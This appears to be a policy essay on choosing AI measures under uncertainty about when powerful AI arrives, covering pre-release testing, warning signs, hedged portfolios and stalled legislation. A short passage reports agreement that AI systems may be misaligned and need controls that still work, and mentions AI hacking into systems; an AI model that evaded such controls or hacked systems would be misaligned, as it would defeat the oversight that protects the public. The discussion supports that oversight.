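In March 2025 Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter, sorted his own advice along these lines. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected powerful AI to arrive soon, probably during President Trump's term. But he was worried about recommending policies that would make sense only if he was right. Until then he had backed four "no regret" actions, which he thought would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

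- building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI
- encouraging governments to monitor the economy, so that they notice changes caused by AI
- investing in chip factories and electricity generation
- spending more on security at the leading AI companies.

Clark then asked whether these would be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!" He thought that in that case people might want more extreme measures that they would regret if powerful AI came late.

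He gave three examples. AI companies could adopt security rules so strict that they made employees miserable at work. If AI came late, these rules would have slowed progress for years, and companies might eventually abandon them. Governments could require independent tests before a model's release, though this would cause delays and perhaps a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047. People could publicise or demonstrate specific misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention. If the danger never appeared, policymakers would be less likely to listen next time, and a demonstration might also inspire someone to misuse AI in that way.

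One of the "no regret" actions, supplying more chips and electricity, is robust to uncertainty about the date but not to disagreement about the goal. Whatever the date, it would help AI companies, including Clark's own, but someone campaigning for a halt would regret it because it would bring superintelligence closer and give inspectors more chips to track.

Of the three costly measures, testing before release has come closest to being compulsory. Trump's June 2026 executive order said it did not authorise any licensing requirement, and *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* recounts that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, set a "voluntary" review of 90 days instead of 30. But after the government made Anthropic withdraw two models, OpenAI reportedly got official approval before it launched GPT-5.6 broadly in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump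 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Clark had imagined independent testers with a legal mandate, whereas this system depends on government requests and on a framework that was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Clark was right to expect a backlash. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the system as involuntary preapproval in practice. The Center for American Progress, which is well to the left of the foundation, makes a similar complaint but accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure and court review. At least some of the backlash is therefore about how the government imposed testing rather than about testing itself.

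Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities resembles the third measure, though Anthropic was describing what its model could already do. The Center for American Progress traces the June order to that announcement, so the publicity influenced policy in about two months. The publicity also hurt Anthropic, since Mythos was one of the models the government then restricted.

Extreme security at AI companies has made the least visible progress. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the White House Accord covers independent auditors and work to stop AI from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways. Those promises might protect other people from a company's AI but would do little to protect the company from spies or dishonest employees.

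### Deciding what would change the plan

A government can also prepare a costly measure and use it only if there is evidence that AI is arriving early. Suppose strict security would do 20 units of good if AI comes early and 8 units of harm if it comes late, and early arrival has a 25% chance. Imposing it immediately would do 1 unit of harm on average. Now suppose the government spends 1 unit on preparation and waits for a warning sign that would appear in 80% of cases where AI comes early and in 10% of cases where it comes late. The expected value is then:

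0.25 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.75 × 0.1 × 8 − 1 = 2.4

Preparing and waiting is now clearly worthwhile. But if the sign appeared in 50% of early cases and 40% of late ones, the result would be −0.9, hardly better than imposing the measure at once. The approach therefore depends on finding a warning sign that is much more common in early cases than in late ones.

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching different signs for different policies. Security policy should respond to demonstrated AI capabilities. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, so government testers need access before release. The testers should also ask whether the new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

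Labour policy can respond to effects economists observe, such as lost jobs, changes in wages and higher productivity. Governments still have to build unemployment insurance and retraining schemes beforehand, but they can decide how much to spend once they see who is losing work. This approach assumes that disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI suddenly replaced a large share of office workers, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs might not appear.

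Sarma and colleagues also suggest two developments that should make planners reconsider a long timeline: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. The second is hard to measure, as the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff estimates shows. They want companies to develop a standard measure, but note that a company may not want to be the only one publishing such figures, for fear of rivals and regulators. They also think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s.

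They don't want these signs to set off automatic responses. By early 2026 AI had passed professional exams and mastered tests their designers had expected to last for years, but no single milestone had changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them.

Mythos was soon a partial exception. It was the kind of sign that Sarma and colleagues recommend using in security policy, and the government did respond. But officials had not agreed on a response beforehand, so they improvised with export controls. They could avoid both improvising and acting automatically if each sign triggered a review with a fixed deadline and a published list of possible measures.

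### A mix of short and long bets

A set of projects can be robust to AI's arrival date even if some of the individual projects are not. Suppose one project does 3 units of good whether AI comes early or late. A second does 10 units if AI comes early and none if it comes late, and a third does 8 units if AI comes late and none if it comes early. If half the money produces at least half the benefit, a funder who splits the money evenly between the second and third projects gets at least 5 units if AI comes early and at least 4 if it comes late, which is more than the first project's 3 in either case.

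In his essay for Forethought, Ord proposes that the people working on AI hold a mix of this kind. He would give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because people are least prepared for it. He calls this hedging, and distinguishes it from betting that AI will come early. He thinks the wider world should hedge more, but that specialists may do too little to prepare for late arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything specialists are working on, but he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones.

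Ord's proposal is mainly about what a community does. One person can't spend half a career on a doctorate and the other half in an urgent job at an AI company, but a funder can support two people who each do one. He wants funders, career advisers and people who build movements to look for gaps across the whole range of work. A security engineer might prepare for 2027 while a first-year student prepares for 2040, even if they agree about when AI will probably arrive.

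Disagreement about dates can help produce a mix of plans for different dates. If people with different forecasts each follow their own, some will prepare for 2028 and others for 2045. If everyone defers to the same few forecasters, perhaps nobody will prepare for the dates those forecasters consider less likely.

Planning for late arrival also changes which ideas seem worth pursuing. Ord suggests being more open to approaches that couldn't work today and less enthusiastic about those that depend on present conditions. A heavy tax on AI companies might have no chance in 2026 but become popular if unemployment reached double digits by 2035. He also recommends spending less time on daily news about which company is ahead.

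### What a missed date costs

Naming a year can damage a forecaster's reputation even when the forecast is good. If someone correctly gives AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, there is a 70% chance that it won't have arrived by then. Listeners who remember only "2028" will then think the forecaster was wrong. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027 because of the attention *AI 2027* received. The damage could also spread to people who warn about AI but never named that year.

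The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down ended up speeding it up by warning that AGI was imminent. They seemed independent of the AI companies, so their warnings worked as free publicity. They also helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus thinks this may partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. He adds that dramatic warnings distract people from current problems such as cybercrime and fake pornography, and that nobody may listen when true AGI arrives.

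Part of this charge is plausible, since forecasts of early AGI do attract money and talented people. Aschenbrenner also used an early date to argue directly for a race. But he wanted the United States to win that race, whereas Marcus mostly blames people who wanted to slow down. Marcus also gives little evidence that officials got the idea from them. The heads of AI companies were making equally early predictions and had their own access to the White House.

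Marcus's argument also assumes that the warnings were badly exaggerated. In mid-2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", partly because he saw no evidence that AI could compete with human scientists. That judgement looks much weaker now that a mathematician has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. If the danger may be close, keeping quiet to avoid exciting investors would leave everyone else less time to prepare.

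People can warn about AI without naming a year, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They then avoid being wrong about a date, but this only partly addresses Marcus's criticism, because saying that AI could kill everyone still advertises its power. Marcus also wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot". So a campaigner doesn't need an early date to argue for preparation.

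### Policies that survive the disagreement

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, is evidence that some policies are robust to different timelines in practice, because its two sides agree on them despite disagreeing by decades about when AI will outperform people at most work. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

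Besides audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government, the two sides agreed on several points:

- Researchers have not solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build controls that work even if it is.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Independent safety researchers should have legal protection.
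- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The two sides could support the same research budget and still disagree about how to divide it. *AI 2027* expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it treats alignment as essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think those other controls can provide much of the protection.

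The point about secrecy applied to a real case within a year, when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of the company's progress. People have reason to want that evidence published whether or not they expect self-improving AI.

Some of the two sides' shared forecasts now look too cautious. Both sides thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than two years earlier, although a mathematician guided the approach until near the end. Their policies don't depend on this forecast, since audits and limits on autonomy matter more if AI improves faster than either side expected.

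Agreement among a few researchers who all take AI's risks seriously is weak evidence of what companies or governments would accept. A September 2026 letter to the US Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), shows somewhat broader support. Its signatories, which ranged from the Future of Life Institute to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits.

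### The limits of robust options

Broad support has not produced a federal law. In mid-September 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI proposals in the Senate, including a ban on superintelligence, none with a timetable for a vote. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. A Republican objection then blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Yet in a September poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

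Sarma and colleagues, Clark and the joint statement together recommend more than a dozen measures that would help at any date, but there is little legislative time to enact them. If Congress passes only one AI law next year, its members will have to decide which measure matters most, and their answer may depend on when they expect AI. They might choose security rules if they expected it in 2028 and training for inspectors if they expected it in 2040.

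Some strategies also don't work if people only half pursue them. A country that only partly funds a crash programme may alarm its rivals without winning the race. If half of the leading companies halt, the other half can carry on and hire staff from those that stopped. Combining a crash programme with a halt is worse still, because subsidies for new data centres make a halt harder to enforce, and a halt makes the data centres less useful. A government can prepare for both by tracking chips and training inspectors, but it can't delay the choice indefinitely. MIRI's treaty, for example, is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research, so a government that waits until it is certain of the date may find that racing is its only remaining option.

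Robust options can also be too weak to matter much at any date. Politicians may like them because they cost little and upset few people. Almost everyone's list of robust options includes independent auditing, but Stan reports that the audits promised under the White House Accord are still voluntary. If an auditor found a dangerous model in February 2027, the Accord would not force the company to stop using it.
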